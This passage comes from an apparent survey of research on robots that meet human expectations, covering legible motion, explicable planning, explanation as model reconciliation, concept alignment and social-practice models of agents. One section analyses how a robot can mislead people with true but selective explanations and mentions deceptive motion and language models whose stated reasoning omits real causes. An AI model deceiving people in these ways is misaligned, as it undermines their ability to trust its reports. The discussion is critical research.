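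Exaggeration also has a limit. In a later experiment by the same group, viewers were more confident about the robot's goal when its path was moderately exaggerated than when it was exaggerated much more. With the extreme path, they also believed more strongly that the robot was going for neither object. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that earlier methods assumed an observer who can see everything the robot does. Their method instead accounts for the observer's viewpoint.

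Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether legible motion helps people work with a robot. Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the possible cups stood close together, participants identified the right one in 33 percent less time with legible motion than with predictable motion. They did not complete the order significantly faster, partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve of the 18 preferred legible motion.

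The tea makers also tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they had expected, although it was less direct. When 16 other people compared videos without having to guess a cup, they chose the predictable motion as the closer match about 70 percent of the time. The tea makers had apparently come to believe they had expected whichever motion helped them. Researchers testing whether a robot's model of people's expectations is accurate should therefore record those expectations beforehand, as the 2013 study did with drawings.

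### Plans close to the expected one

For an arm on a tabletop, a straight line is a reasonable first guess at what people expect. There is no such default for a longer task, such as delivering parcels around a building. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, therefore give the robot two models. One is its own model of its actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. The other is an estimate of the model that a person has of the robot. An explicable plan is a plan π that the robot can carry out and that minimises

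cost(π) + distance(π, expected plan)

The expected plan is the best one according to the person's model. The robot can't simply carry it out, because it may be impossible or use far too many resources.

Kulkarni and colleagues measure the distance in three ways, comparing the actions in the two plans, the links by which one action makes the next possible, and the states that the plans pass through. The first measure ignores order. A self-driving car that moves into the left lane and then turns on its left indicator performs the same actions as one that signals first, so the distance between their plans is zero by this measure. Comparing states distinguishes the plans, because only the first car changes lanes with its indicator off.

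To relate these distances to people's judgements, Kulkarni and colleagues asked 20 licensed drivers to watch simulated drives and mark each of the car's actions as explicable or not. They fitted a statistical model to the answers and used it to guide the planner. Ten people then judged plans for 13 new problems. The explicable plans scored higher than the most efficient plans on all 13, and in seven cases they were also less efficient. Nine people judged plans for a delivery robot, and the planner did similarly well. The most efficient plan was often to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, while the explicable plan was to make two trips.

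The estimate of what drivers expect came from a questionnaire answered by 20 drivers, all of whom agreed that the car should signal before changing lanes. Opinions were divided on two of the eight questions, including one about passing a parked emergency vehicle, so the designers left these points out of the model. In the published tally for a question about four-way stops, 15 of the 20 wanted the car to wait until the intersection was clear. But according to the text, most preferred that it go when its turn came, and the designers built this into the model. If the tally is correct, the model contradicts what most of these drivers expected.

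Most of the questions were about what the car *should* do, so the answers were normative expectations. The designers turned them into limits on what the car *can* do. For example, because most drivers thought the car should keep to the centre of its lane, the car in the person's model cannot accelerate while edging sideways. Like the social laws of Shoham and Tennenholtz, these limits leave no room for violations. The planner cannot distinguish a passenger who doesn't understand why the car is drifting from one who understands and disapproves. An explanation might satisfy the first passenger but probably not the second.

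### Explaining the difference

The robot can correct the person's model instead of changing its plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to someone who doesn't know this. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan look right. The robot doesn't need to mention its torso, because tucking the arm lowers the torso anyway.

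*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this line of work, defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan the best plan in that model too. Telling the person every difference between their model and the robot's would always work, but might overwhelm them with irrelevant facts. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sufficient set of changes. Their program changes one fact at a time in the person's model and checks whether the robot's plan has become the best one. The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot can.

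Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from the post room to Ana's office. Ana doesn't know that boxes now block the door on the shortest route, or that someone has unlocked the courtyard gate.

| Route | Ana's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Through the door | 4 minutes | Impossible |
| Across the courtyard | Impossible | 6 minutes |
| Along the corridor | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |

Ana expects the robot to use the door, but its best route is across the courtyard. The smallest explanation is that the door is blocked and the gate is open. If Ana learns only that the gate is open, she will still think the door is quicker. If she learns only that the door is blocked, she will expect the robot to use the corridor. The robot may also know that the lift is out of order, but it can leave this out because the lift doesn't affect any of the routes.

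The robot could also take the corridor, which is three minutes slower than the courtyard. It would then need to explain only that the door is blocked. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let a planner make this choice by minimising

(number of facts to explain) + α × (extra cost compared with the robot's best plan)

The corridor scores 1 + 3α and the courtyard scores 2, so the robot takes the corridor if α is below 1/3 and the courtyard if it is above. A designer might choose a low α for a robot with a poor radio link and a high one for a robot with a weak battery.

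In their demonstration, a robot in a collapsed building has to take a photograph for a commander outside. With a low α, the robot clears rubble from a passage and explains one change to the commander's map. With a higher α, it uses a gap opened by the collapse and explains three changes. The search is slow because the program has to solve a new planning problem for every version of the person's model it considers. One problem about a robot bartender, with ten differences between the models, took more than an hour and a half.

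### Explanations in a simulated rescue

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical study with the same main title as the 2017 paper, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues examined how people give and receive such explanations. In the first experiment, 22 students took the robot's part. They had to convince a teammate with an outdated map that a given route was correct and optimal, by marking changes on the map. Twelve could mark as much as they liked, and they mostly gave all the differences. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible. Most of them produced the smallest complete explanation, which is not very surprising because their instructions came close to defining one.

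Many participants added written comments, and some compared the costs of different routes. Some also left out facts that a teammate could work out from a completed journey. For example, if the robot has just driven down a corridor, a teammate doesn't need to be told that the corridor is clear.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps and had to decide whether the robot's route was the best one or merely possible. Players earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation usually gave the right answer. Players asked less often when the route was already the best one on the player's own map, but still did so about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to players avoiding risk and to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. The counts behind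 these rates add up to 447 plans, but 27 players with 12 maps each make only 324, so the rates are best treated as rough.

The experiment shows that people can use lists of changes to check a route. It did not test whether a robot can estimate what someone believes, because the researchers supplied the map and so knew what it contained. Most players said their trust in the robot had grown, but all its explanations were true and none of its routes would have failed, so the game could not show whether they would have trusted a less reliable robot as much.

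The smallest explanation isn't always the one people want. There may be several of the same size, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value formally equivalent ones differently. For example, if either a wet floor or a private meeting would explain a detour, Ana might consider only the meeting a good reason.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes that the person instead ask about a specific alternative. Ana could ask, "Why didn't you take the corridor?" The planner would plan again with a route that must use the corridor, and report that this takes nine minutes instead of six. The robot would not have to guess which alternative Ana had in mind.

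### When the words differ too

Ana and the robot disagree about whether the gate is open, but both their models include a gate. In the self-driving car study, however, the two models had different names for some actions, and the designers matched them by hand. A robot that has learned to find its way from camera images may have nothing in its model that corresponds to a gate.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on most of the planners above, and his colleagues have argued that AI systems need an interface made of symbols that people already have names for, because people give advice in these terms ("don't use the fire door") and expect explanations in them. Without such symbols, model reconciliation could not give Ana any facts she would understand. The argument leaves open whether a system should also use these symbols in its own reasoning.

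However, as with the label *Library*, the robot and Ana may use the same word for different concepts. The robot might have learned to apply "blocked" to any doorway with an object in it, even a light chair that Ana would push aside. Its explanation, "The door is blocked", would then mislead Ana, even though it fits the robot's use of the word.

Differences in concepts can also mislead a robot about what people want. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's values from their actions. It shows that an observer who neglects these differences can get people's values systematically wrong, and proposes inferring a person's concepts and values together.

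An example with invented numbers shows how the error arises. Every morning Ana walks to the kitchen along a corridor hung with paintings, although the route through the loading bay is shorter. The robot's model classes both routes as passages, but Ana may think of the loading bay only as a place for lorries. Suppose the robot starts with a 20 percent probability that Ana likes the paintings enough to prefer the corridor. If she regards both routes as passages, she takes the corridor 90 percent of the time when she likes the paintings that much and 10 percent when she doesn't. If she doesn't regard the loading bay as a passage, she always takes the corridor.

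A robot that assumes Ana shares its concepts calculates, after one morning:

P(likes the paintings) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

A robot that gives even odds to whether Ana regards the loading bay as a passage averages over both possibilities:

P(likes the paintings) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55) ≈ 0.30

After five mornings in the corridor, the first robot assigns a probability of more than 99.9 percent to Ana liking the paintings. The second assigns 28 percent to that, and now assigns 89 percent to her not regarding the loading bay as a passage. If Ana has no interest in the paintings, more data has made the first robot more confident in a false conclusion, and it might start taking her visitors on tours of the paintings.

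Watching Ana for more mornings would not help the second robot much either, because both remaining explanations predict the same walk. Asking her whether she ever goes through the loading bay would help more. The robot also depends on its designer having considered that she might see the loading bay differently. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) list a related problem as still open, that of getting an agent to recognise when its representation cannot express what a person is trying to teach it.

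Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more broadly that AI systems and people must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The example supports part of this, since the first robot cannot interpret Ana's choice correctly without knowing what she was choosing between. But the remedy in the 2023 paper works on concepts and values at the same time, so the claim is more convincing as a point about how aligning values depends on aligning concepts than as a rule about which to do first. Knowing people's values can also help identify their concepts. Someone who knew that Ana was always in a hurry and disliked the paintings could infer that she had not considered the shorter route.

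### Slower routes and hidden facts

Meeting people's expectations can make a robot's plans less efficient. In the rescue game, the robot's best routes had an average plan cost of 5.5 units and needed 2.5 facts to explain. Routes that needed no explanation had a plan cost of 16. Chakraborti and colleagues also imagine a Mars rover whose latest update lets it carry all its samples at once. The rover meets a Martian who knows only the old version, and it collects and drops samples solely to avoid alarming the Martian.

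The designer can limit the robot's extra effort by raising α or capping the plan's cost. The robot's effort is also only part of the total. In the tea experiment, its less direct movement let people start their own work sooner. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's formula does not yet include people's effort. It counts the facts in an explanation but leaves out how hard they are to understand and how much work it takes to make sense of an unexpected route.

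Sometimes the expected plan is better. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the delivery robot may spill the drink on the electronic device if it carries both on one tray. The person's model penalizes carrying them together because of this risk, but the single trip is still optimal in the robot's model. An unexpected plan can be a sign that the robot's model needs correcting, though model reconciliation, as Chakraborti and colleagues define it, changes only the person's model.

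The more serious objection is that a robot that meets expectations can hide what it knows. Suppose α is low, so the robot takes the corridor and tells Ana that the door is blocked. This is true, and once she knows it, the corridor is the best route in her model. But the robot knows that the courtyard is three minutes quicker, and Ana now wrongly believes that it took the best route available. The commander in the rescue demonstration is misled in the same way when the robot clears the rubble. The planner can produce this result without being instructed to deceive anyone, because its formula rewards short explanations and has no term for how accurate the person's beliefs are afterwards.

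Researchers are aware that these methods can mislead people. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception, where a robot can choose the path that makes the wrong goal look likely. Kulkarni and colleagues mention that a robot could deceive people by reinforcing their wrong expectations. Mirsky and colleagues point out that disclosing facts selectively can change someone's decision even if every fact disclosed is true.

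Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 paper on explanation contains a partial solution. They call an explanation monotonic if it still holds whatever else the person later learns about the robot's model. "The door is blocked" is not a monotonic explanation of the corridor route, because it fails as soon as Ana hears about the gate. No true explanation of that route could be monotonic, since the corridor is not the best route in the robot's own model. A robot limited to monotonic explanations would therefore have to take the courtyard and mention the gate, which would make its explanation longer. Letting Ana ask questions would help less, because she believes the gate is locked and so has no reason to ask why the robot didn't go that way.

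These guarantees apply to planners that compute an explanation from the same model they use to choose the plan. A language model can write a fluent reason for an action even when something else led to it. Mirsky and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning such models write out can omit factors that influenced the answer. They suggest using a language model to propose, from conversation, what a person may believe or want, and storing each proposal in an explicit record with its evidence and uncertainty. People could then inspect and correct the record, but the guarantees would still fail if the language model had misunderstood the person.

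Mirsky and colleagues also want researchers to judge such agents by whether people rely on them and check them when they should, since judging by approval alone can favor a persuasive agent that is wrong. They add that explaining something does not necessarily improve a person's understanding. With Ana's robot, someone could easily test her understanding by asking her a week later for the quickest way to the post room.

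## Social practices as descriptions of what is normally expected, from 2014

Much of what people expect of each other comes from routines. On a school morning, parents expect the children to bring their bags to the car, and the children expect a parent to drive, without anyone having to negotiate. From 2014, the computer scientist Frank Dignum and colleagues argued that agents need descriptions of such routines, because single norms, fixed scripts and planning from scratch all work badly for everyday interaction.

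In *From Autistic to Social Agents*, Dignum, Hofstede and Prada (2014) consider a reviewer whose conference review is due by 25 November. If reviewers weighed only the long time a review takes against the minimal penalty for lateness, many would be late. Most deliver on time because it is the norm, most others do, and they want the committee's respect. A partner's stay in hospital excuses a late review, but a party usually doesn't. An agent that stores only the deadline cannot represent these reasons and excuses. Dignum and colleagues want agents to represent the social effects of every action alongside its practical ones, and conclude that adding a norms module to a BDI agent will not make it social.

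Scripts, such as the one for restaurants, cover a whole episode, but people don't keep to them. According to *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems* (Cranefield and Dignum, 2019), a robot that follows a fixed protocol will therefore break down and lose people's trust. A robot that plans everything from scratch avoids this, but has to consider every way the person might react.

Many agent programs fall between these extremes, with ready-made plans and conditions for using them. *Social Practices* (Dignum, 2022) gives an example in 2APL, a language for programming BDI agents. The agent has to get children to school and tries its rules in order. The first rule is for frosty mornings: start the car from an external power supply, put the children in and drive. The second is to put the children in and drive. If the power cable won't attach, the agent moves on to the second rule and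 puts the children in the car, but the car won't start. If the designer restricts the second rule to mornings without frost, the agent instead has no rule left and gives up.

According to Dignum, the condition about frost both helps the agent select a rule and states what the plan needs in order to work. A separate description of the situation could help the agent select the rule instead. In *Contextualized planning using social practices*, Dignum and Dignum propose making such descriptions central to an agent's deliberation. In their example, firefighters at a burning tanker truck expect the police to make the road safe, so they don't check the road themselves.

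### Materials, meanings and competences

The idea of a social practice comes from sociology, mainly from a 2002 article by Andreas Reckwitz and from *The Dynamics of Social Practice* (2012) by Elizabeth Shove, Mika Pantzar and Matt Watson. A social practice is a routine, shared way of doing something. It consists of materials (the physical things involved, including people's bodies), competences (the skills and knowledge it requires) and meanings (the understandings, beliefs and emotions that go with it).

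In the school run, the materials include the car, the bags and the road to school, and the competences include knowing how to drive. The meanings are less obvious. For example, letting a child sit in front on her birthday marks her special position that day. Dignum suggests that arriving in a large SUV may signal wealth or status, while arriving by bicycle may signal concern for the environment.

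The sociologists treat the practice as the main thing to explain, and people as those who carry it on. Dignum instead takes the point of view of one agent that has to decide what to do, and summarises what a practice offers it in two informal rules:

Perceive(resources) ⇒ Expect(activities) ∧ Expect(competencies)

Done(activities) ⇒ physical(postconditions) ∧ social(postconditions)

An agent that notices the things that belong to a practice can expect the people there to perform certain actions and to know how. Once they have done so, the agent can assume that both the physical and the social results have occurred, although it can see only the physical ones.

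### The school run, slot by slot

Dignum rearranges the three parts into four blocks for use by a computer and divides each block into slots. Fred and Madeleine are the parents, and Carlos and Claire are their children.

| Slot | Taking the children to school |
|---|---|
| **Context** | |
| Roles | Father, mother, child, neighbour, neighbour's child |
| Actors | Fred, Madeleine, Carlos, Claire and others |
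| Affordances | Carrying five people, carrying bags, cycling |
| Resources | Three cars (Fred's, Madeleine's, the neighbours'), bicycles, coats, school bags |
| Places | Home, school, the route between them |
| Time | 8:00 to 8:30 |
| **Meaning** | |
| Purpose | The children are at school on time |
| Promoted values | The car promotes self-enhancement, the bicycle self-transcendence |
| Counts-as rules | Being on time counts as showing respect for the teacher; parking in the designated place counts as being careful |
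| **Expectations** | |
| Plan pattern | Get ready, then either drive, park and let the children out, or leave them with the neighbour |
| Norms | Everyone in the car wears a seatbelt; the parent obeys the traffic rules |
| Strategies | The parent checks the children's seatbelts; all children but the oldest sit in the back |
| Start condition | Breakfast is over, or it is 8:30 |
| Duration | 20 minutes |
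| **Activities** | |
| Possible actions | Driving, singing, cycling, fastening seatbelts |
| Requirements | The parent can drive and knows where to park; the children can get from the car park into the school |

A "strategy" here is a trigger and an action that people expect to follow it. Self-enhancement is roughly the pursuit of one's own success, and self-transcendence is concern for others and for nature.

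The expectations block separates what people normally do, described by the plan pattern and strategies, from what they ought to do, described by the norms. The restaurant script and OntoPret did not distinguish between the two. With this description, an agent can treat the youngest child sitting in front as unusual and the same child not wearing a seatbelt as a violation.

The meaning block puts "counts as" rules inside the routine that gives them their purpose. An agent that knows Fred's children walked in at 8:50 can conclude that Fred showed the teacher respect, which can't be observed directly.

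Two of the slots conflict. The time slot ends at 8:30, but 8:30 is also the latest start, and the drive takes 20 minutes (30 in the formal version of the same table). A reader will understand that the family usually leaves between 8:00 and 8:30. A program that treated the time slot as a condition would drop the practice at 8:30, even if the family had only just left.

### Landmarks

The plan pattern divides the morning into phases. Each consists of some actions, γ, and a landmark, φ, which is the state that those actions should bring about:

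| Phase | Actions | Landmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the children and the bags | The children are ready with their bags |
| 2 | Everyone gets in and a parent drives | The car is at the school |
| 3 | Park | The car is in a safe place |
| 4 | The children get out and walk in | The children are at school |
| 5 | The children go to the neighbour, who drives | The children are at school |

γ₁φ₁ ; ((γ₂φ₂ ; γ₃φ₃ ; γ₄φ₄) + γ₅φ₅)

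The semicolon means "then" and the plus sign means "or". After the first landmark, the family either goes through phases 2 to 4 or hands the children over to the neighbour. Each landmark is also the reason for the actions that lead to it. People can choose how to get from one landmark to the next, so the parent can choose the route, the children can leave their coats at home in summer, and they can all talk about whatever they like.

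A designer can make the phases as large or small as seems useful. If the pattern specifies every action, the practice becomes a fixed script. The choice of landmarks also determines what the agent treats as a departure from the practice. A father who lets the children out at the kerb and drives on never reaches the third landmark, so the agent would treat this as a departure, though most parents would probably still call it a school run.

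### Three definitions in words

Dignum defines nearly all the slots in dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about what is true after an action. In the definitions, [A : γ]φ means that φ will be true after the people in group A do γ, whatever else happens. CB_A φ means that φ is a common belief in A, which is like Lewis's common knowledge but with belief in place of knowledge.

The definition of a prohibition is short:

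F(A : γ) = [A : γ]V

V marks a state as a violation. The people in A are forbidden to do γ if doing it always leads to a state marked V, and obliged to do γ if not doing it leads to such a state. An agent can reason about what to do after a forbidden action because the action still leads to a state, whereas in the traffic laws of Shoham and Tennenholtz no state followed a forbidden move.

A full norm adds a role, a condition, and what an offender must do to make amends. It applies to people who play the role and *believe* that the condition holds. A driver who sees a red light therefore has to stop, but the definition creates no obligation for a driver who missed the light while looking at the children, although a police officer would say that this driver had to stop too.

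The definition of a strategy captures what people expect each other to do. A is everyone involved in practice sp, and B is whoever should act:

strategy(φ, DO(B : γ), sp) iff
CB_A(CB_B(φ)) ∧ CB_A(active(sp)) → CB_A(DO(B : γ))

If everyone believes that B is aware of φ and that the practice is under way, then everyone believes that B will do γ next. For instance, once the whole family is in the car, they all expect Fred to drive off, and Fred knows that they do. This is an empirical expectation in Bicchieri's sense. Normative expectations have no such definition, and the norm about seatbelts does not refer to what anyone thinks others ought to do.

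The third definition is for "counts as". Action α₁, done by anyone in role r, counts as action α₂ in context c if the following holds throughout c for every φ, where a is whoever plays the role:

if [α₂]φ, then [a : α₁]φ ∧ CB_A([a : α₁]φ)

If α₁ counts as α₂, then α₁ achieves everything α₂ would, and everyone involved believes that it does. For example, if a lecturer's raising a hand counts as starting the lecture, the lecturer can fulfil an obligation to start the lecture by raising a hand. Starting the lecture need not achieve everything that raising a hand does, because raising a hand also leaves the lecturer's hand in the air.

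The clause about common belief is important for social effects such as respect, which exist largely because people think they do. If the teacher regards punctuality as the least parents should do and not as a sign of respect, the clause is false, so being on time does not count as showing respect at this school. This seems right as an account of respect. It also means that an agent can't apply the rule until it knows what the teacher thinks, and Dignum's account provides no way to find out.

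Two further assumptions rule out misunderstandings. One is an axiom that whenever a practice is active, everyone involved commonly believes that it is. The other is a condition on belief. For each actor, the model links every state to the states that the actor considers possible. Dignum requires these links to be serial (each state has at least one), symmetric and transitive. Together, these properties mean that each state is also linked to itself, so an actor always considers the actual state possible and can never believe anything false. For example, Fred cannot get the children ready for school on a public holiday by mistake. Lemaignan and colleagues' robots, by contrast, could represent people with false beliefs. A designer could allow for false beliefs in this model by substituting the weaker condition used in standard logics of belief.

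### When the car does not start

Dignum describes how Fred, as a BDI agent, would use the practice. The start condition holds because breakfast is over. Fred already has the goal of getting the children to school and knows how to drive, so Fred can take the parent's role. Fred then adopts the practice's expectations, including that the children will fetch their bags, and doesn't plan for everything else they might do. The first landmark is a good moment to check that the bags are there. Fred only has to plan the route, which on most days Fred already knows.

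An agent may be in several contexts at once, as at a staff party in a library. Under Dignum's rule, the expectations of the smallest context apply. The party is only part of what happens in the library, so its expectations apply, and guests who talk loudly are behaving normally. The rule does not settle cases in which two contexts overlap and neither contains the other. For example, if Fred takes a work call at breakfast and finishes it in the car, the call overlaps with the drive, and the children may expect to sing while the caller expects quiet.

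If the car does not start, Fred looks for another object with the same affordance and finds Madeleine's car, whereas the 2APL agent gave up. The neighbour is another option in the plan pattern. The agent gets both of these sensible ideas from the description of the practice, without a special rule for flat batteries. But formally, an object is available if it is in the place where the practice happens. The description has no slot for the fact that Madeleine has to drive to work in the other direction, which Fred would need to ask about first.

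Sometimes a person, not a car, fails to do what others expect. Dignum wants an agent to distinguish someone who tried from someone who didn't, because the consequences can differ, and introduces an operator H for attempts:

H_a φ iff, for some action α, DO(a : α) ∧ ⟨a : α⟩φ

The angle brackets mean that φ is true after at least one possible outcome of the action. If Madeleine drives towards the school and gets stuck behind an accident, she has attempted to deliver the children. However, the definition does not refer to what a person wants. Driving can end in a crash, so by this definition Madeleine attempts to crash every time she drives. Adding a condition about goals would fix this, and the logic already has an operator for them.

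### How practices differ from norms and conventions

*Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) compares practices with several other kinds of social rule. They differ most clearly in what people gain by following a rule and in what happens when someone doesn't.

| | Convention | Social norm | Social practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Keeping right on a busy pavement | Moving aside to chat with a friend | Going shopping together |
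| Meaning | None | Fitting in with society | Its own, such as spending time together |
| Setting | Many situations | Many situations | A particular time, place and set of people |
| Social reward | None, since following it is in one's own interest | A small one, for being a good member of society | Status as someone who promotes what the practice stands for |
| When someone breaks it | The person bumps into others | Others object | Others adapt, or switch to another practice |

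One kind of rule can grow into another. People in a pedestrian area may keep right at first because they are used to it. Once nearly everyone does so, keeping right is the easiest way to get through, and the habit has become a convention. If people come to think that keeping right is good in itself, it becomes a social norm, and someone may keep right even on an empty street in the middle of the night. Mellema and colleagues consider practices the most fundamental of these rules, because they have the fewest constraints and the other kinds can emerge from them.

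Bicchieri would probably describe the night walker differently, because nobody else is on the empty street to keep right or to expect the walker to. The walker may have a habit of keeping right, or may follow something closer to a moral rule.

Mellema and colleagues say that someone who departs from a practice bears "no special onus". Children playing football, for example, can agree to use one goal if they have only one. But a father who left the children at home would have to justify it, at least to the school. The claim fits Dignum's version of a practice better when applied to single slots. Nobody minds if the children don't sing in the car, because singing is only a possible action, but an unfastened seatbelt breaks a norm that the practice contains. An agent could use the slots to decide whether to adapt to a departure or object to it.

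The comparison also shows that any agent that interprets behaviour can mistake people's motives. On a road with a limit of 120 kilometres an hour, some people drive at 100 to protect the environment. Once this becomes a practice, observers may take anyone who drives at 100 to care about the environment, but some of these drivers will just be distracted. Mellema and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can see the motive, so people infer the meaning from the behaviour. An agent that assumed every slow driver cared about the environment would sometimes be wrong, in the same cases as many human observers.

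### The morning coffee robot

Cranefield and Dignum connected social practices to working BDI agents in 2019. In their scenario, a care robot looks after a disabled man who lives alone. Every morning the robot wakes him and serves coffee, he takes his pills, and they read the newspaper together. His eyesight is poor, so he looks at the pictures while the robot reads the articles aloud. Both the robot and the man are programs written in Jason, a platform for BDI agents.

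Without a social practice, the robot has three plans for waking the patient, which it tries in order: talking to him, shaking him and opening the curtains. The simulated patient sleeps through the talking. Shaking wakes him but leaves him in a bad mood, and he then reads the newspaper for only 20 units of time. Waking to daylight would leave him in a good mood, and he would read for 40 units, but the robot doesn't open the curtains because he is already awake.

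The "morning routine" practice applies when the robot is at the patient's home, the morning isn't over, and the home has pills, a newspaper subscription, coffee pods and a machine for them. It has four landmarks:

| Landmark | Must come after | Associated action |
|---|---|---|
| Patient awake | | Robot opens the curtains |
| Pills taken | Patient awake | Patient takes the pills |
| Coffee served | Patient awake | Robot makes coffee from a pod |
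| Patient mentally stimulated | Pills taken, coffee served | Both read the newspaper |

About every half second, the robot checks which practices fit the situation, selects one, and looks for landmarks it has just reached. It suspends any of its own intentions that have the same goals, so that it doesn't wake the patient twice. When all the earlier landmarks are complete, it starts the next one.

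The third landmark requires that someone has served the coffee, but the associated action is only to make it. To fill this gap, the robot searches its stock of plans for one that includes making coffee from a pod and ends with the coffee served. It finds a plan to make the coffee and then serve it, and carries out both steps.

With the practice in place, the robot opens the curtains first, the patient wakes in a good mood, and they read for longer. This confirms that the mechanism works, but it isn't evidence that the practice suits real patients, because Cranefield and Dignum wrote both the practice and the moods. Moving the curtains to the top of the robot's list of plans would also have prevented the bad mood. But the practice adds an order between activities that the separate plans lack, and it can hold preferences that apply only in certain contexts, such as how the patient likes to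 wake when his family is due to visit. Cranefield and Dignum left a comparison with agents that don't use practices for later work, along with scenarios that use every part of a practice.

The program uses only the context conditions and the plan pattern, with a single action for each landmark. In describing the full practice, Cranefield and Dignum include a norm that the robot should ask whether the patient wants coffee before making any. They also observe that he might take cold or weak coffee as a sign that the robot does not care about his wellbeing. The program includes neither point, so the robot makes coffee without asking, and even a cold cup would complete the landmark.

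The landmarks can also make the robot less flexible than a person. If the patient refused his pills one morning, the robot would never start on the newspaper, because that landmark must come after the pills. It would also do nothing else to keep him mentally stimulated until the practice lapsed at the end of the morning, because it had suspended its own intention to do so. A human carer would probably ask what was wrong, and might well read him the paper anyway.

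### Practices that everyone shares

Shove and colleagues stress that people change a practice a little each time they perform it. Dignum assumes for simplicity that practices are given and fixed, but suggests that later work could add learning and probabilities. An agent with a fixed practice would still expect the family to travel by car after they had all taken up cycling.

Under Dignum's definition, several mornings are instances of the same practice only if they have the same plan patterns, norms, strategies and requirements. If somebody plays a role on one morning, somebody must play it on all the others. This separates cases that people would group together. If the neighbour drives on Tuesday and nobody plays the neighbour's role on Wednesday, the two mornings belong to different practices. Likewise, a single father's school run is a different practice from one in which a mother also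 takes part.

Someone also has to write the practices down. Dignum reports that this is relatively simple, because people can describe their own routines easily and precisely when asked. Cranefield and Dignum add that people naturally describe a routine in phases, such as being up and in the living room before drinking tea. Neither work presents interviews to support these claims, but they are plausible, given how closely Bower and colleagues' students agreed about what happens in a restaurant.

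Researchers have also tried to use social practices outside simulation. *On the Pertinence of Social Practices for Social Robotics* (2018) proposes that a robot use them to work out its own role and the roles of the people around it. In a later project, described on AI4Europe's *social interactions robots* page, Umeå University and Örebro University used a Pepper robot to explore the practical obstacles to doing this, with getting coffee as an example practice.

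None of these works compared an agent's interpretation of a situation with people's. Dignum's formalization has a worked example but no experiment, the coffee robot's patient is simulated, and Mellema and colleagues argue from cases they chose themselves. Such a comparison would have to include people who disagree with each other. For example, the patient might say that coffee comes first and the pills can wait, while his nurse says the pills come first. The robot's designer could write down either version, but the axiom that everyone involved shares the practice would be false.

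## Measuring human norms and copying their form, from 2015

Psychologists can test Dignum's claim that people easily describe their own routines. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, wanted to find out what form norms take in people's minds and then give artificial agents norms of that form. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed that the human norm system has four properties: people learn norms flexibly even though norms share a general logical format, they store norms in a structured way, each context activates its own norms, and people keep updating what they have learned. Two years later Sarathy and colleagues, a group that included all three, objected that formal norms need not correspond to anything in the human mind, and that few cognitive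 scientists had studied how people represent norms.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives a good argument for explicit norms. An agent that has only learned which action is best in a situation cannot say which norm it followed, or notice that two norms conflict. This partly answers the objection that a robot's norms only have to produce the right behaviour, just as a calculator can add without doing it the way people do. But it doesn't show that explicit norms should have the same form as human ones. The case for copying people depends on whether it helps an agent learn from them or anticipate what they will have in mind.

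### Eight photographs

In the first 2017 experiment, 100 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, looked at photographs of everyday scenes. There were eight scenes in all, including a library, a beach, a boardroom and a jogging path, and each person saw four. For each photograph they had 60 seconds to type as many actions as they could. Some typed what one is "allowed" to do there, others what one is "not allowed" to do, and others what one is "supposed" to do. These were the most common permissions for two of the scenes:

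| Library | People who typed it | Jogging path | People who typed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 84% | Walking | 87% |
| Studying | 68% | Running | 87% |
| Sitting | 47% | Jogging | 53% |
| Checking out books | 47% | Talking | 53% |
| Using computers | 32% | Listening to music | 33% |
| Learning | 32% | Biking | 27% |
| Being quiet | 32% | Looking at birds | 27% |

The two lists share no items. Only five of the 56 most common permissions appeared in more than one of the eight scenes. People tended to type the most common actions first.

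These figures are rougher than they look. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 19 people for the library and 15 for the jogging path, so one more person typing "reading" would have raised its share by about five points. The researchers also counted "listening" and "listening to music" as different actions, which makes people seem to agree less and the scenes seem more distinct.

People also leave out of their lists whatever seems too obvious to type. Fewer than half of the participants typed "sitting" for the library, though the rest almost certainly didn't think it was banned. In the second experiment, 360 people therefore judged actions that the researchers supplied. Each photograph came with 14 actions, shown one at a time. Seven were "local" actions from the top of that scene's own list, and seven were "imported" from other scenes. For the library, the imported actions included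 running (from the jogging path), eating (from the beach) and talking (from the restaurant).

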